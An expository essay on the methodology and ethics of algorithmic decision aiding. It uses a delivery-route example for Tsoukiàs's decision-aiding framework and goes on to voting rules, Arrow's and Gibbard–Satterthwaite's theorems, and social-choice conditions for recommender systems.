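# Axioms, Computation, Data and Legitimacy in Algorithmic Decision Aiding

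## Decision aiding and the conditions a recommendation must meet

Decision aiding means helping someone decide by building a formal model of the choice and deriving a recommendation from it. Some authors call it "decision support". Hospitals use it to organise shifts, banks to rate applicants for credit, and airlines to set fares. The client is the person or body that asks for the recommendation. The analyst builds the model, or designs the software that will later issue recommendations. The affected people bear the consequences of the decision, whether or not anyone consulted them.

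Friends, lawyers and psychotherapists also help people decide. According to Tsoukiàs, in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, decision aiding differs in using a language that is formal (it reduces the ambiguity of ordinary speech) and abstract (it does not depend on the field in which the problem arises). This language gives participants common terms and lets analysts reuse old models on new problems, but it communicates less well than ordinary speech and can restrict intuition. In *On the concept of decision aiding process*, Tsoukiàs (2003), who knows of no proposal to use formal modelling for weddings or divorces, therefore treats it as a choice that both client and analyst should be able to justify.

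### Where the framework comes from

The practice grew out of operational research, the application of scientific and mathematical methods to running organisations. The field began with British work on early radar. Tsoukiàs dates this start to just before the Second World War, while Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Research*, place it during the war. After the war, practitioners moved into industry and civil government. According to Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, they mostly kept assuming that society shared their aims, as it had in wartime. C. West Churchman, one of the field's American founders, attacked that assumption in 1968, arguing that anyone who tries to improve a system takes on an ethical problem about the whole system. In the following decades, British critics complained that only rich and powerful organisations could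 afford operational research. British practitioners also quarrelled over whether to set entry qualifications and adopt a code of ethics. Tsoukiàs tentatively dates the end of that quarrel to 2001, when the British operational research society changed its statutes to allow a register of practitioners.

Meanwhile, software had begun to give advice by itself. The literature on decision support systems, which organise information for managers, goes back to the 1970s. *Social Responsibility of Algorithms* (Tsoukiàs, 2020) traces the development from these systems to software agents and the recommender systems that guide shoppers through huge catalogues. The spread of such software revived the ethical debate and prompted *Is there an ethical Operational Research?* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2022), which sets out the conditions that a formal method has to meet.

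### The four products, for a delivery route

Tsoukiàs describes the decision-aiding process by the four things client and analyst produce together: a description of the problem situation, a problem formulation, an evaluation model and a final recommendation. For example, the owner of a delivery firm with one van, one driver and twelve customers to serve each day might complain that the round takes too long and ask an analyst for help.

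The description of the problem situation sets out who has a problem, why it is a problem, who decides, how much the client will commit to solving it, and who will bear the consequences. Formally, it is a triple P = ⟨A, O, S⟩, where A is the set of participants, O the stakes they bring and S the resources they commit. In the firm, the participants are the owner, the dispatcher who draws up the round, the driver and the customers. The owner cares about wages and fuel, and the driver about the length of the day and a decent lunch. An analyst who includes only the owner in A has overlooked the person who will drive the route before any mathematics begins.

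The problem formulation turns the complaint into a formal problem, Γ = ⟨A, V, Π⟩. A is the set of actions open to the client, and V is the set of points of view from which to compare them. Π, the problem statement, specifies what to do with the actions, for instance choose the best one, rank them all or sort them into classes. "The round takes too long" might become the problem of choosing, among all orders in which the van can visit the twelve customers, the one with the least driving time. There are 12!, or 479,001,600, such orders, but the formulation has already ruled out moving two customers to another day, and V contains only time. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2025), whose running example is also a delivery route, observes that analysts tend to minimise distance or duration because these are the classical objectives, and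 far fewer consider where the driver wants to stop for lunch.

The evaluation model is what textbooks usually mean by "the model". Tsoukiàs writes it as M = ⟨A\*, {D, E}, G, U, R⟩, and in the firm the parts look like this:

- A\* is the final set of alternatives: the orders that reach every customer during opening hours.
- D lists the dimensions that describe them, and E gives the scale of each: driving time, in minutes.
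- G holds the criteria, meaning dimensions to which a preference attaches: fewer minutes are better.
- U represents uncertainty, such as traffic on the ring road.
- R is the operator that condenses all this into a result: add up the minutes and take the smallest total.

Suppose the model ranks an eastern tour first, which takes 312 minutes and uses the ring road twice. A western tour takes 327 minutes, but it avoids the ring road and passes a place where the driver can park and eat around noon. The model ranks the western tour lower because its only criterion is duration, which doesn't account for the lunch stop.

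Better computation makes an omission of this kind more serious. Someone who plans a round by hand cannot explore every order, so the plan usually leaves some slack, and Bellenguez and colleagues point out that drivers adapt their practice within it. An algorithm that efficiently minimises driving time removes this slack. In 1983, Landry, Malouin and Oral proposed four checks on the model that can help the analyst notice the omission. The analyst asks whether the concepts suit the problem, whether the model is logically consistent, whether its results agree with experimental data, and whether people can use it in everyday work.

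The final recommendation translates the result back into the client's language, here a list of stops with arrival times. Tsoukiàs wants the analyst to take three precautions before handing it over. Sensitivity analysis varies the parameters to see when the answer changes. If each crossing of the ring road takes more than seven and a half minutes longer than the model assumes, the western tour becomes the faster one, so the case for the eastern tour depends on one traffic estimate. Robustness analysis tests how a solution performs when things go badly. On a day when each crossing takes twenty minutes longer, the eastern tour needs 352 minutes and the western tour still needs 327. An owner might well accept fifteen extra minutes on ordinary days to save twenty-five on bad ones. Legitimation means finding out whether the participants accept the result, and why. Tsoukiàs warns that without legitimation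 the result may never be implemented.

The client and analyst seldom complete the four products in a single pass. If the driver objects to the eastern tour, the analyst can add the midday stop to V and rebuild the model. Data from real rounds suggest that the first model often misses something. In 2021 Amazon opened a research challenge on delivery routes, with scientific support from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Amazon (2021) told participants that a route's quality is "not exclusively defined by its theoretical length, duration, or cost", and that experienced drivers have tacit knowledge of the places they serve.

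Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, fitted their models to 6,112 routes from the resulting data and tested them on 3,072 others. The drivers departed systematically from shortest-time tours and tended to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting the next. Models that included only the cost of travelling between zones predicted routes that crossed between groups 11 to 18 percent more often than the drivers had. Once the researchers added a reward for staying within a group, the predictions came within 6 percent of the drivers' count. Drivers therefore act on something that a pure travel-cost objective leaves out. The results don't show whether the drivers' routes were also better, because the researchers scored the models on how closely they matched what the drivers did.

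### Recommendation and decision

Tsoukiàs defines a decision as an irreversible allocation of resources to tasks or actions, and a recommendation as advice to make such an allocation. The list of stops is a recommendation, so it does not commit the firm to anything. The firm decides when the dispatcher loads the van and sends it out. The dispatcher can still phone the driver and change the plan, but cannot recover the hours and fuel already spent. In 2020 Tsoukiàs found devices that decide in this strict sense mainly in the low-level control of machines such as self-driving vehicles. He judged that most systems thought to make decisions, for example in credit scoring or university admissions, really make recommendations. He added that people rarely contest these recommendations, which makes the distinction less sharp in practice.

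### One client or many

The delivery firm's owner and analyst can talk to each other. Bellenguez and colleagues distinguish this setting, in which an analyst advises one client on one problem, from designing software that computes recommendations for a whole class of problems. An analyst who organises shifts for a hospital's emergency department is advising a client, while one who writes a supply-management package or a recommender system (software that selects or ranks items, routes or actions for many users) is designing for clients they may never meet. Work can also move from one setting to the other. Airline yield management, which adjusts ticket prices to predicted demand, began as a project for a specific client and became a product that others could customise.

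The main difference for the analyst is timing. With a single firm, the analyst may learn about the lunch stop in the second week and revise the formulation. With routing software for hundreds of firms, the analyst has to settle the actions, the points of view and the operator R before any dispatcher uses the software, and afterwards only the addresses and traffic data change from day to day. The software then issues automated recommendations, meaning that no analyst examines the particular case. Bellenguez and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to consult all the users beforehand, partly because some future users do not yet have the job in which they will use the tool.

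### Three dimensions

In either setting, Bellenguez and colleagues hold, the use of a formal methodology has an axiomatic, an algorithmic and a pragmatic dimension.

The axiomatic dimension establishes the conditions under which analysts can use a model or an algorithm meaningfully and usefully. An axiom is a precisely stated property that a method must satisfy. A conclusion is meaningful, in the technical sense, if it stays the same under every permissible change of measurement scale. A routing method fails on this dimension if it ranks tours by averaging customer priorities coded 1, 2 and 3 for low, medium and high, because the codes 1, 2 and 10 express the same order but can change which tour ranks first.

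The algorithmic dimension covers the size of the solution space, the computing resources and the necessary data, including their availability, accessibility, storage and quality. A routing method fails on this dimension if it is still searching for the shortest tour when the vans have to leave, or if it finishes in time but uses travel times recorded before a bridge closed.

The pragmatic dimension concerns the conditions under which a decision-aiding process is valid and legitimate. A routing method fails on this dimension if the dispatcher cannot use its output, or if drivers refuse a tour that was planned without asking them about their breaks.

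The labels are easy to misread. Data quality belongs to the algorithmic dimension, so an analyst who takes "algorithmic" to mean "fast enough" will miss the closed bridge. "Pragmatic" covers both validity and legitimacy.

A model is valid if it meets the analyst's technical standards and is useful to the client, who should be able to recognise it as an answer to the question at hand. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, include respect for accepted axioms among these standards, so validity overlaps with the axiomatic dimension.

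Legitimacy is the standing that a recommendation and the process behind it have in the wider organisation or society, including among people who took no part in the exchange between client and analyst. Accounts differ on whether this standing comes from the procedure that led to a decision or from the decision's results.

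## Formulating the problem and deciding what to automate

Before calculating anything, the analyst has to decide which actions are open to the client, what makes one option better than another, which limits are firm, whose interests count, and what area and period the model covers. Clients usually agree to these choices, but Bellenguez and colleagues think they are unlikely to realise how much a different choice would change the result. For example, a new shopping centre may add two hundred jobs in its own town, but if shops in the neighbouring town lose a hundred and fifty, the gain across both towns is only fifty. A study covering only the first year would also miss any shops that close in the third.

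### The parts of a decision problem

Textbooks in operational research usually sort problems by the method that solves them. Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, start instead from what the client can tell the analyst. They define a decision problem as dividing a set of alternatives into classes in a way that is relevant to the client's concerns. Their formulation, Γ = ⟨A, D, Π⟩, replaces the points of view V in the earlier formula with D, the dimensions that describe the alternatives. To specify the problem statement Π, the analyst decides whether to compare the alternatives with one another or with an outside standard, and whether the resulting classes have an order. This gives four kinds of problem:

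- Ranking compares alternatives with one another and produces ordered classes. Choosing the best delivery tour is a ranking with two classes, the chosen tour and the rest.
- Rating compares alternatives with a standard and produces ordered classes, as when a bank sorts applicants into good, acceptable and poor risks by fixed thresholds.
- Clustering compares alternatives with one another and produces classes without an order, such as groups of customers with similar habits.
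- Assignment compares alternatives with a standard and produces classes without an order, as when a hospital sends patients to departments according to their symptoms.

The choice matters to a firm that wants help selecting suppliers. If the analyst ranks the suppliers, one comes first even when all are poor, whereas all may fail if the analyst rates them against a quality standard.

D should contain only what Colorni and Tsoukiàs call separable dimensions. A dimension is separable if the client would use it to choose between two alternatives that are otherwise identical. When a hospital picks a department for a patient, the patient's symptoms usually pass this test and height does not. The test keeps the model small, but it depends only on the client's preferences. If the owner of the delivery firm doesn't care about the driver's lunch stop, the stop fails the test. In *The Social Responsibility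 of Operational Research*, Churchman's collaborator Ackoff (1974) held that professionals must consider the interests of people whom a decision affects but who take no part in making it. By that standard, the lunch stop may belong in the model even if the owner doesn't care about it.

Clients seldom arrive with a complete set of alternatives, and Colorni and Tsoukiàs prove that constructing the set is itself a decision problem. The analyst builds a rough first set from what the client already cares about, divides it into classes and checks whether the client is satisfied. If not, the analyst adds a dimension or a variable and divides the enlarged set again.

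In their example, Alice is thinking of submitting a paper to a very selective conference. She can buy a cheap flight now, but she will get her money back only if the paper is accepted. She can also wait and risk a fare above her department's budget, or not submit at all. If she dislikes risk, not submitting looks rational, though she finds it frustrating. Separating the cost of reserving a seat from the cost of the ticket leads her to a fourth option, which no calculation over the first three could have produced. She could pay a small fee to hold the low fare until the conference decides.

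Constraints need the same scrutiny. Colorni and Tsoukiàs describe a client who wants to serve all 20 districts of a city with as few facilities as possible. Let xⱼ be 1 if the city opens a facility in district j and 0 otherwise, and let γᵢⱼ be 1 if a facility in district i would serve district j and 0 otherwise. The analyst then minimises Σⱼ xⱼ, subject to Σᵢ γᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ 1 for every district j. If full coverage costs too much, the analyst can move coverage from the constraints to the objectives. A new variable yⱼ is 1 if district j is served and 0 otherwise, the constraint becomes Σᵢ γᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ yⱼ, and the client wants to maximise Σⱼ yⱼ while minimising Σⱼ xⱼ.

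After this change, some districts may go without service. In a smaller city with seven districts in a row, where each facility serves its own district and the ones next to it, serving everyone takes three facilities. Two facilities can serve six districts, leaving out the first, the fourth or the seventh. These three plans tie if the analyst counts districts, but if the analyst counts inhabitants, the best plan leaves out whichever of the three districts has the fewest people. Both are reasonable readings of "cover as much as possible", and a client who is told only the final plan will not know that the analyst chose between them.

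### Objectives that nobody examined

Ormerod and Ulrich recount that Churchman wanted operational research to consider purposes and consequences as well as better means. A case from Ackoff, retold by Bellenguez and colleagues, shows why. Analysts optimised a money bonus for a group of workers, who rejected it, and conflict followed. A bonus of free time satisfied all parties. The analysts had proposed money only because they thought of rewards as money.

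In the formal terms above, the schemes in their set A differed in amount but not in kind, so better optimisation would only have refined an offer that the workers did not want. One case cannot show how often this happens, but Bellenguez and colleagues give a general reason to expect it, which is that analysts tend to fit new problems to the methods they already know. A specialist in combinatorial optimisation, for example, is inclined to see combinatorial problems everywhere.

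Leaving out a dimension of the problem can do as much damage as leaving out an alternative. Tsoukiàs describes a case reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in which a retailer's automatic pricing took account of the number of nearby competitors. Rich neighbourhoods had many competing shops and poor ones had few, so the retailer sold the same stapler at a discount in rich neighbourhoods and at full price in poor ones. Tsoukiàs adds that the retailer did not necessarily intend this.

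If a pricing rule uses only competition, an analyst will find no reference to income in it. The link between prices and income appears only when someone compares the prices with income data, which the model leaves out. The rule may also work exactly as the client asked, since a shop without rivals has less reason to offer discounts. An analyst can still map the resulting prices before launch and show the client who would pay more. The client could then knowingly accept the pattern, or cap the price difference between areas and give up some revenue.

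### Where the standard of rationality comes from

An analyst who questions a client's objective needs a standard to appeal to. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2018), in *On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes*, take theirs from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. By their definition, people make a decision more rational when they examine something they had taken for granted and change it so that they can answer criticism better. Critics may object that the decision ignores the facts, that it violates justified expectations, or that it does not express what the decision-maker really wants. Meinard and Tsoukiàs distinguish four approaches according to which of these matters the analyst treats as beyond question, and illustrate each with a client who must decide where to station ambulances.

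In an objectivist approach, the analyst takes the formulation of the problem as objectively correct. For example, if a client asks for the fewest stations from which ambulances can reach every village within a given time limit, the analyst solves that problem without asking where the limit came from. This approach suits work where an outside authority prescribes the methods and checks the results. In the French department of Ille-et-Vilaine, for instance, consultants who plan the management of natural areas must follow a botanical institution's rules on what to study and how to value it.

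A conformist approach takes people's expectations as fixed. For example, the analyst finds out which ambulance layouts residents and clients in other regions accepted, and proposes one unlikely to cause an outcry. This approach suits situations with firmly established roles, where the client mainly wants the decision to fit existing governance. French action plans for Natura 2000, a European network of protected sites, are one such case. The plans are voluntary by law, so consultants look for measures that the people concerned will endorse.

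An adjustive approach takes the client's own preferences as given. The client may prioritise some areas and have a view on how much public money to spend, and the analyst looks for the layout that best matches these preferences. This approach suits cases where the client's initiative takes precedence over outside experts and established roles. For example, the department of Gironde had run a water policy without formal objectives since 1999, and hired consultants in 2014 to help it clarify and rank its aims.

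A reflexive approach leaves everything open to question, including the client's preferences. An analyst and client discussing ambulances might conclude that the problem is more about making some residents feel looked after than about where to station the vehicles. In 2016 the department of Charente-Maritime asked for a strategy on vulnerable natural areas, modelled on other departments' strategies. The consultants realised that the department had not yet settled what the policy was for, and they first reworked the question with it. Meinard and Tsoukiàs recommend this approach when the system is hard to predict, several parties share the decision, and no outside authority, established pattern of roles or client's initiative dominates. They consider an objectivist approach best suited to a simple system in which one person decides.

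The analyst can use these criteria to determine which approach a situation allows, but not whether that approach's fixed point is justified. An authority can impose a poor response-time target, and a client can sincerely hold priorities that neglect the villages with the least influence. A reflexive approach can bring such problems into the discussion, but it takes more time and makes the analysis harder. Meinard and Tsoukiàs find that tools are largely independent of approaches, so the analyst's approach cannot be inferred from the software. The same covering model could be used in all four. Residents who learn only that the ambulance service "used optimisation" therefore do not know whose standard it applied.

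### Automation as a choice

Automation makes the formulation harder to reconsider. Tsoukiàs insists that automating is a choice, since there are many processes around us that nobody thinks of automating. He says managers in industry have automated production mainly to increase profits, although they often gave quality as the reason. They have also done it for safety or to spare workers dangerous tasks. When a process concerns the public, as university admissions do, he thinks the choice to automate it should be open to democratic participation.

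The choice need not cover the whole process. Bellenguez and colleagues use a scheme by Cummings and Bruni that splits a decision system into a moderator, which runs the process, a generator, which builds the options, and a decider, which picks one. People can perform each component, hand it to software or share it. In the delivery firm, the division looks like this:

| Component | Its work in the delivery firm | What the designer must fix before automating it |
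|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Notices that the rounds are unsatisfactory and turns this into a precise question | When planning starts, which customers and hours it covers, when to call a person |
| Generator | Builds possible tours and evaluates them | The data and their format, the variables, the constraints, the search method |
| Decider | Picks one tour | The criteria, the rule that combines them, what to do about ties |

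When people do all this by hand, the components overlap. A dispatcher who cannot find a satisfactory tour for twelve customers may change the question by moving two of them to tomorrow. If the designer has fixed the question, the software will keep searching for a tour that serves all twelve. Bellenguez and colleagues explain that users cannot reconsider such settings at every run without repeating much of the analysis and losing the time that automation was supposed to save.

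A firm that automates the generation of alternatives automates part of the decision, because constructing the set of alternatives is itself a decision problem. The person who makes the final choice therefore has less control than it may seem. A dispatcher choosing among three tours without a midday stop is limited in the same way as a manager choosing among three money bonuses. The dispatcher can add a stop and recompute the tour only if the designer included stops among the variables from the beginning.

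### What nobody discussed about airline prices

An automated method can have effects far beyond the problem it was built for. One example is yield management, which American Airlines introduced and which became popular from the late 1970s. It adjusts both ticket prices and the number of seats on offer. Tsoukiàs points out that the companies chose it for profit and competitive advantage, while customers, who had no say, found the same product at very different prices. Several economic models can compute such prices, and he says it is unknown whether anyone debated which one to use.

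Train and bus operators later took up the method. According to Bellenguez and colleagues, it changed the industry's business model and what travellers are willing to pay, and it may also have affected tourism, house rentals and the environment. They object that neither the company nor society ever discussed the overall effect, and they take no position on whether it was good.

Bellenguez and colleagues also write that nobody could have imagined these effects. This weakens the complaint, because a discussion in the 1970s could hardly have covered them. The complaint applies better to charging different fares for the same flight, which was part of the method's design and which an airline could have raised with passengers at the start. Effects on housing decades later were much harder to foresee. They are also hard to attribute to the method, since the United States deregulated its airlines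 in 1978 and travel would have changed anyway. Tsoukiàs compares unforeseen effects to those of new drugs. Good design and preliminary tests can deal with many of the known risks, but only extensive testing and monitoring will reveal the others.

### Questions to settle before choosing a method

Tsoukiàs says that anyone considering automating a decision process should ask who decides to automate it, for what reasons, who will pay the cost and who is liable for the results. The answers affect how the problem is formulated. If the owner of the delivery firm buys routing software to save the dispatcher an hour of planning, automating the generator may be enough, and the dispatcher can still consider the driver's day. If the owner wants to cut the wage cost of each delivery, the objective will be to minimize duration, and the driver will lose the slack that a hand-made plan leaves.

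The owner pays for the licence, but the driver may lose a lunch break, and residents may have to put up with vans in their street. The description of the problem should include all of them as participants, even those who never meet the analyst.

Aviation settled long ago who is liable for automatic pilots. Tsoukiàs notes that the airlines are liable, and that certification, training and a chain of responsibilities keep this clear. A small delivery firm has no such arrangement by default. If a route leaves the driver no time to rest and the van crashes, the owner, the dispatcher and the software company can each blame the others. The firm should establish in writing who is liable before it compares routing algorithms.

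## Choosing a method by the properties it satisfies

Once client and analyst have agreed on the problem, the analyst must still choose R, the operator that turns the information in the model into a result. R is called an aggregation rule when it combines several people's votes or ratings, or scores on several criteria, into one result. Bellenguez and colleagues count the choice of a voting rule among the technical decisions that clients usually cannot control and whose consequences only the analyst can assess. This choice gives the analyst considerable power, because the rule can determine the outcome even when everyone agrees on the data.

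### Nineteen nurses and three shift patterns

Suppose a hospital's emergency department wants to adopt one of three shift patterns. Pattern A has eight-hour shifts, B ten-hour shifts and C twelve-hour shifts. The 19 nurses rank them like this:

| Number of nurses | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 6 | C | B | A |

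Plurality voting counts only first places, so A wins with 7 votes against 6 each for B and C. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with 21 points against 20 for C and 16 for A. A third rule picks the pattern that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. C wins under this rule because it beats both A and B by 10 to 9.

The ballots are complete and correctly counted, but each rule uses them differently. Plurality counts only first places, so it picks a pattern that ten of the nineteen nurses rank last. The Borda count also gives credit for second places, of which B has nine. Pairwise comparison uses only which of two patterns more nurses prefer. Anyone who sees the ballots before choosing the rule can therefore choose the winner, so the department should settle on a rule before the nurses vote. It can then judge the rules only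 by their general properties, because there are no results yet.

### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority does not always produce a winner, though it may seem the most natural of these rules because a majority of the nurses prefer C to either alternative. *Algorithmic Decision Theory* (Tsoukiàs, 2009) gives an example with seven examiners and four candidates. Three examiners rank the candidates A-B-C-D, two C-A-B-D, one B-D-C-A and one B-C-D-A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever candidate the examiners appoint, there is another whom most of them prefer.

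The Borda count avoids the cycle, but its winner can change when a losing candidate withdraws. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, B wins with 14 points, ahead of A with 13, C with 12 and D with 3. If D withdraws, A wins with 8 points to B's 7, although no examiner has changed their mind about A and B. In a call for tenders, a bidder with no chance of winning could decide which rival gets the contract by staying in or withdrawing.

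In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that problems of this kind are unavoidable. Instead of studying rules one by one, he asked which rules have all of certain desirable properties. In his framework, a finite number of people each rank a fixed set of alternatives, possibly with ties. A list of everyone's rankings is a profile, and a rule assigns a social preference to each profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states his conditions in their now standard form:

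- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, society strictly prefers x to y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preference between any two alternatives is also society's in every profile, whatever the others want.
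- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if everyone ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, society also ranks x against y the same way in both.

The theorem is that, with more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. His first proof has four steps:

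1. Suppose every voter ranks some alternative b either first or last. Then society must also rank b first or last. If it did not, there would be alternatives a and c such that society ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. Now let every voter move c above a. Because b is at one end of every ballot, nobody's comparison of b with a or c changes. By independence, society still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, and therefore a at least as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, which contradicts weak Pareto.
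2. Let all voters start with b in last place and move it to first place one after another. Society ranks b last at the start and first at the end. By step 1, b can never be in between, so there is one voter whose move takes it from the bottom of the social ranking to the top.
3. Let this voter rank a above b and b above c. The others order a and c however they like, but leave b where it was at the moment of the switch. Everyone now compares a with b as they did just before the switch, when society ranked b last, so society prefers a to b. Everyone compares b with c as they did just after it, when society ranked b first, so society prefers b to c. It follows that society prefers a to c, as this voter does, even if all the others disagree.
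4. The voter therefore decides every pair that does not include b. Repeating the argument with c in place of b produces a voter who decides between a and b. This must be the same person, since the move in step 2 changed society's ranking of a and b.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives another proof, which is closer to the examiners' cycle. It starts with three voters who rank three alternatives without ties. There are 6²¹⁶ ways to assign a social ranking to every profile, a number with 169 digits. Independence and weak Pareto leave only eight candidate rules. Three are dictatorships, one follows the majority, and one follows the minority unless the voters are unanimous. Each of the other three contradicts one particular voter unless all agree. D'Antoni finds a profile that produces a cycle for every rule except the dictatorships, and proves the same for any larger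 number of voters. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) extends the argument to rankings with ties.

The theorem shows that no rule comes with a guarantee covering all possible ballots, but it does not make every collective result arbitrary. For the nurses' ballots, pairwise majority gives a good ranking of C, B, A. An analyst who already has the client's data may not need a guarantee for all ballots, but someone designing voting software for many hospitals has to prepare for any rankings the nurses might submit.

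A single client can face the same difficulty if criteria take the place of voters. But the analogy is imperfect. Tsoukiàs points out that criteria are few and can differ in importance, and that the analyst often has prior information about them. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that unrestricted domain is inappropriate for moral criteria because a criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives only one way. An analyst should therefore check that the theorem's conditions suit the problem before invoking it.

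### Relaxing the conditions

Analysts can sometimes drop unrestricted domain because they know something about people's preferences in advance. If the shift patterns differ only in length, each nurse may have a favourite length and like the other patterns less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that, if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same scale, pairwise majority always produces a ranking, and the median voter's favourite comes first.

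Fifteen of the nineteen nurses fit this pattern. The other four rank A-C-B, perhaps because they want short days or, failing that, as few working days as possible. These four ballots are enough to make Black's result fail, since the median nurse's favourite is B but C wins the pairwise comparisons. The analyst could declare the four ballots invalid, but Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, object that this only forces voters to misreport what they want. Discussion before the vote may work better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked.

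The department could also ask for more than a ranking by having each nurse grade every pattern as excellent, good, acceptable or poor. The analyst would then rank the patterns by their median grades. This cannot produce a cycle, and the order of A and B depends only on their own grades. With an odd number of voters, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover ballots of this kind.

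Grading works only if "good" means roughly the same to every nurse. If people may differ greatly in where they draw the line between grades, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one alternative to another does not remove the problem unless those strengths can be compared between people.

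If the analyst has only rankings and any profile may occur, one of the other conditions must be given up. Without independence, the analyst can use the Borda count, but its result can depend on candidates who cannot win. Some authors consider giving up independence a small loss. Gerry Mackie uses the American presidential election of 2000 to argue that so-called irrelevant alternatives are often relevant. Independence requires that the social ranking of Gore against Bush not depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was on the same ballot.

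One way to relax the requirement of a social ordering is to let society be indifferent between x and y and between y and z while still preferring x to z. Allan Gibbard proved that, under any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, some group decides whenever its members agree, and each member can block a strict preference opposite to their own. If the group has only one member, that person is a dictator.

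Outranking methods, which analysts use for problems with several criteria, can produce an intermediate result that isn't a ranking. One option outranks another if the criteria in its favour carry enough weight and none of the opposing criteria has a veto. Tsoukiàs compares this to the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The analyst then needs another procedure to turn the comparisons into a ranking, and has to explain that procedure too.

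### Strategic voting

So far the nurses have reported their preferences truthfully, but the Borda count gives the six who rank C-B-A a reason to misreport theirs. If two of them write C-A-B instead, B drops from 21 points to 19, A rises to 18, and C wins with 20. Even one nurse doing this could produce a tie between B and C. Every nurse still ranks B and C in the same order as before, so this works only because the Borda count violates independence.

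Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a paper of 1975, proved that hardly any rule is immune to this. Their theorem concerns rules that always select exactly one winner from at least three alternatives and place no restriction on preferences. Every such rule has at least one of the following defects:

- It is dictatorial: the same voter's favourite wins in every profile.
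- It is imposing: some alternative can never win, whatever the ballots.
- It is manipulable: in some profile, a voter gets a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

The first two are unacceptable in most votes, which leaves manipulation. Some authors see no great harm in it, but Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons for concern. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to, and the ballots then won't show how popular it was. Well-informed voters gain influence over the others, and people waste effort working out how to vote.

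Single-peaked preferences help here too. If all the nurses had them, selecting the median nurse's favourite would give nobody a reason to lie. A random rule can also prevent manipulation, but Gibbard later proved that it does so only if it amounts to a lottery over rules under which either at most one ballot counts or at most two alternatives can win. For example, the department could draw one nurse's name and adopt that nurse's favourite. No nurse could then gain by lying, but pattern A would have a 7 in 19 chance of winning even though most nurses rank it last.

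A rule may also return several winners, but the department can adopt only one pattern, and the theorem applies again under any fixed way of choosing among the winners. Finally, a successful misreport is very hard to compute under some rules, which is a practical obstacle but does not contradict the theorem.

### What the approach shows about recommender systems

A recommender system often has to combine the opinions of many people as well. In collaborative filtering, the software uses other people's ratings to predict how one user, the active user, would rate titles that this user has not yet rated. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, asked which prediction rules meet four conditions modelled on Arrow's:

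- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any set of ratings and makes a prediction for every title that someone has rated.
- **Unanimity:** if all other users rate one new title above another, so does the prediction.
- **Independence:** the predicted order of two new titles depends only on the ratings of those two titles and of the titles the active user has already rated. The latter show how similar the users are.
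- **Scale invariance:** the predicted order stays the same if any user's ratings are all multiplied by a positive number or all shifted by a constant. A critic who uses a scale of 100 should not count for more than one who awards up to five stars.

They conclude that, with more than two new titles, only one kind of rule satisfies all four. The system selects one other user, the "nearest neighbour", and ranks the new titles in that person's order. If the neighbour has not rated some of them, the system turns to a second user for those, and so on. This is milder than a political dictatorship, because the system can choose a different neighbour for each active user based on shared tastes, but it still discards almost everything the other users reported.

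Pennock and colleagues then weaken scale invariance. The order of titles must still stay the same when each user adds a constant of their own to all their ratings, but multiplication has to preserve the order only when everyone's ratings are multiplied by the same number. The rule must then rank titles by a weighted average of the other users' ratings, with no negative weights. Suppose Ben rates two films 9 and 5, Cleo rates them 2 and 4, and both count equally. The first film leads by 11 to 9. If Cleo adds 5 to both of her ratings, it still leads, by 16 to 14. But if she multiplies them by 2.5, to 5 and 10, the second film leads by 15 to 14, although her opinion of the films hasn't changed.

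Two early systems, GroupLens for news articles and Ringo for music, used weighted averages. They satisfied independence and the weaker scale condition but not full scale invariance. Systems that weight users by the correlation between their ratings can also violate unanimity. If the active user tends to dislike what others like, the others' weights are negative, and the system may rank a title below one that everyone likes less. A method by Cohen, Schapire and Singer uses only the order of each person's ratings. It can produce cycles, and the step that removes them makes the method violate independence.

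Pennock and colleagues suggest restoring scale invariance by converting each user's ratings to a range from 0 to 1, based on the user's lowest and highest rating. This violates independence, because the highest rating may belong to a third new title. But a designer could set the zero point and unit of each user's scale using only the titles that the active user has already rated, then take a weighted average of the converted ratings. If Cleo stretches all her ratings, her unit stretches with them and the effect cancels out. The theorem seems to exclude this method, yet it appears to meet all four conditions as worded, provided that no user has given all the familiar titles the same rating. The nearest-neighbour result therefore needs a stronger assumption, under which the scale for new titles can change while the ratings of familiar ones stay the same.

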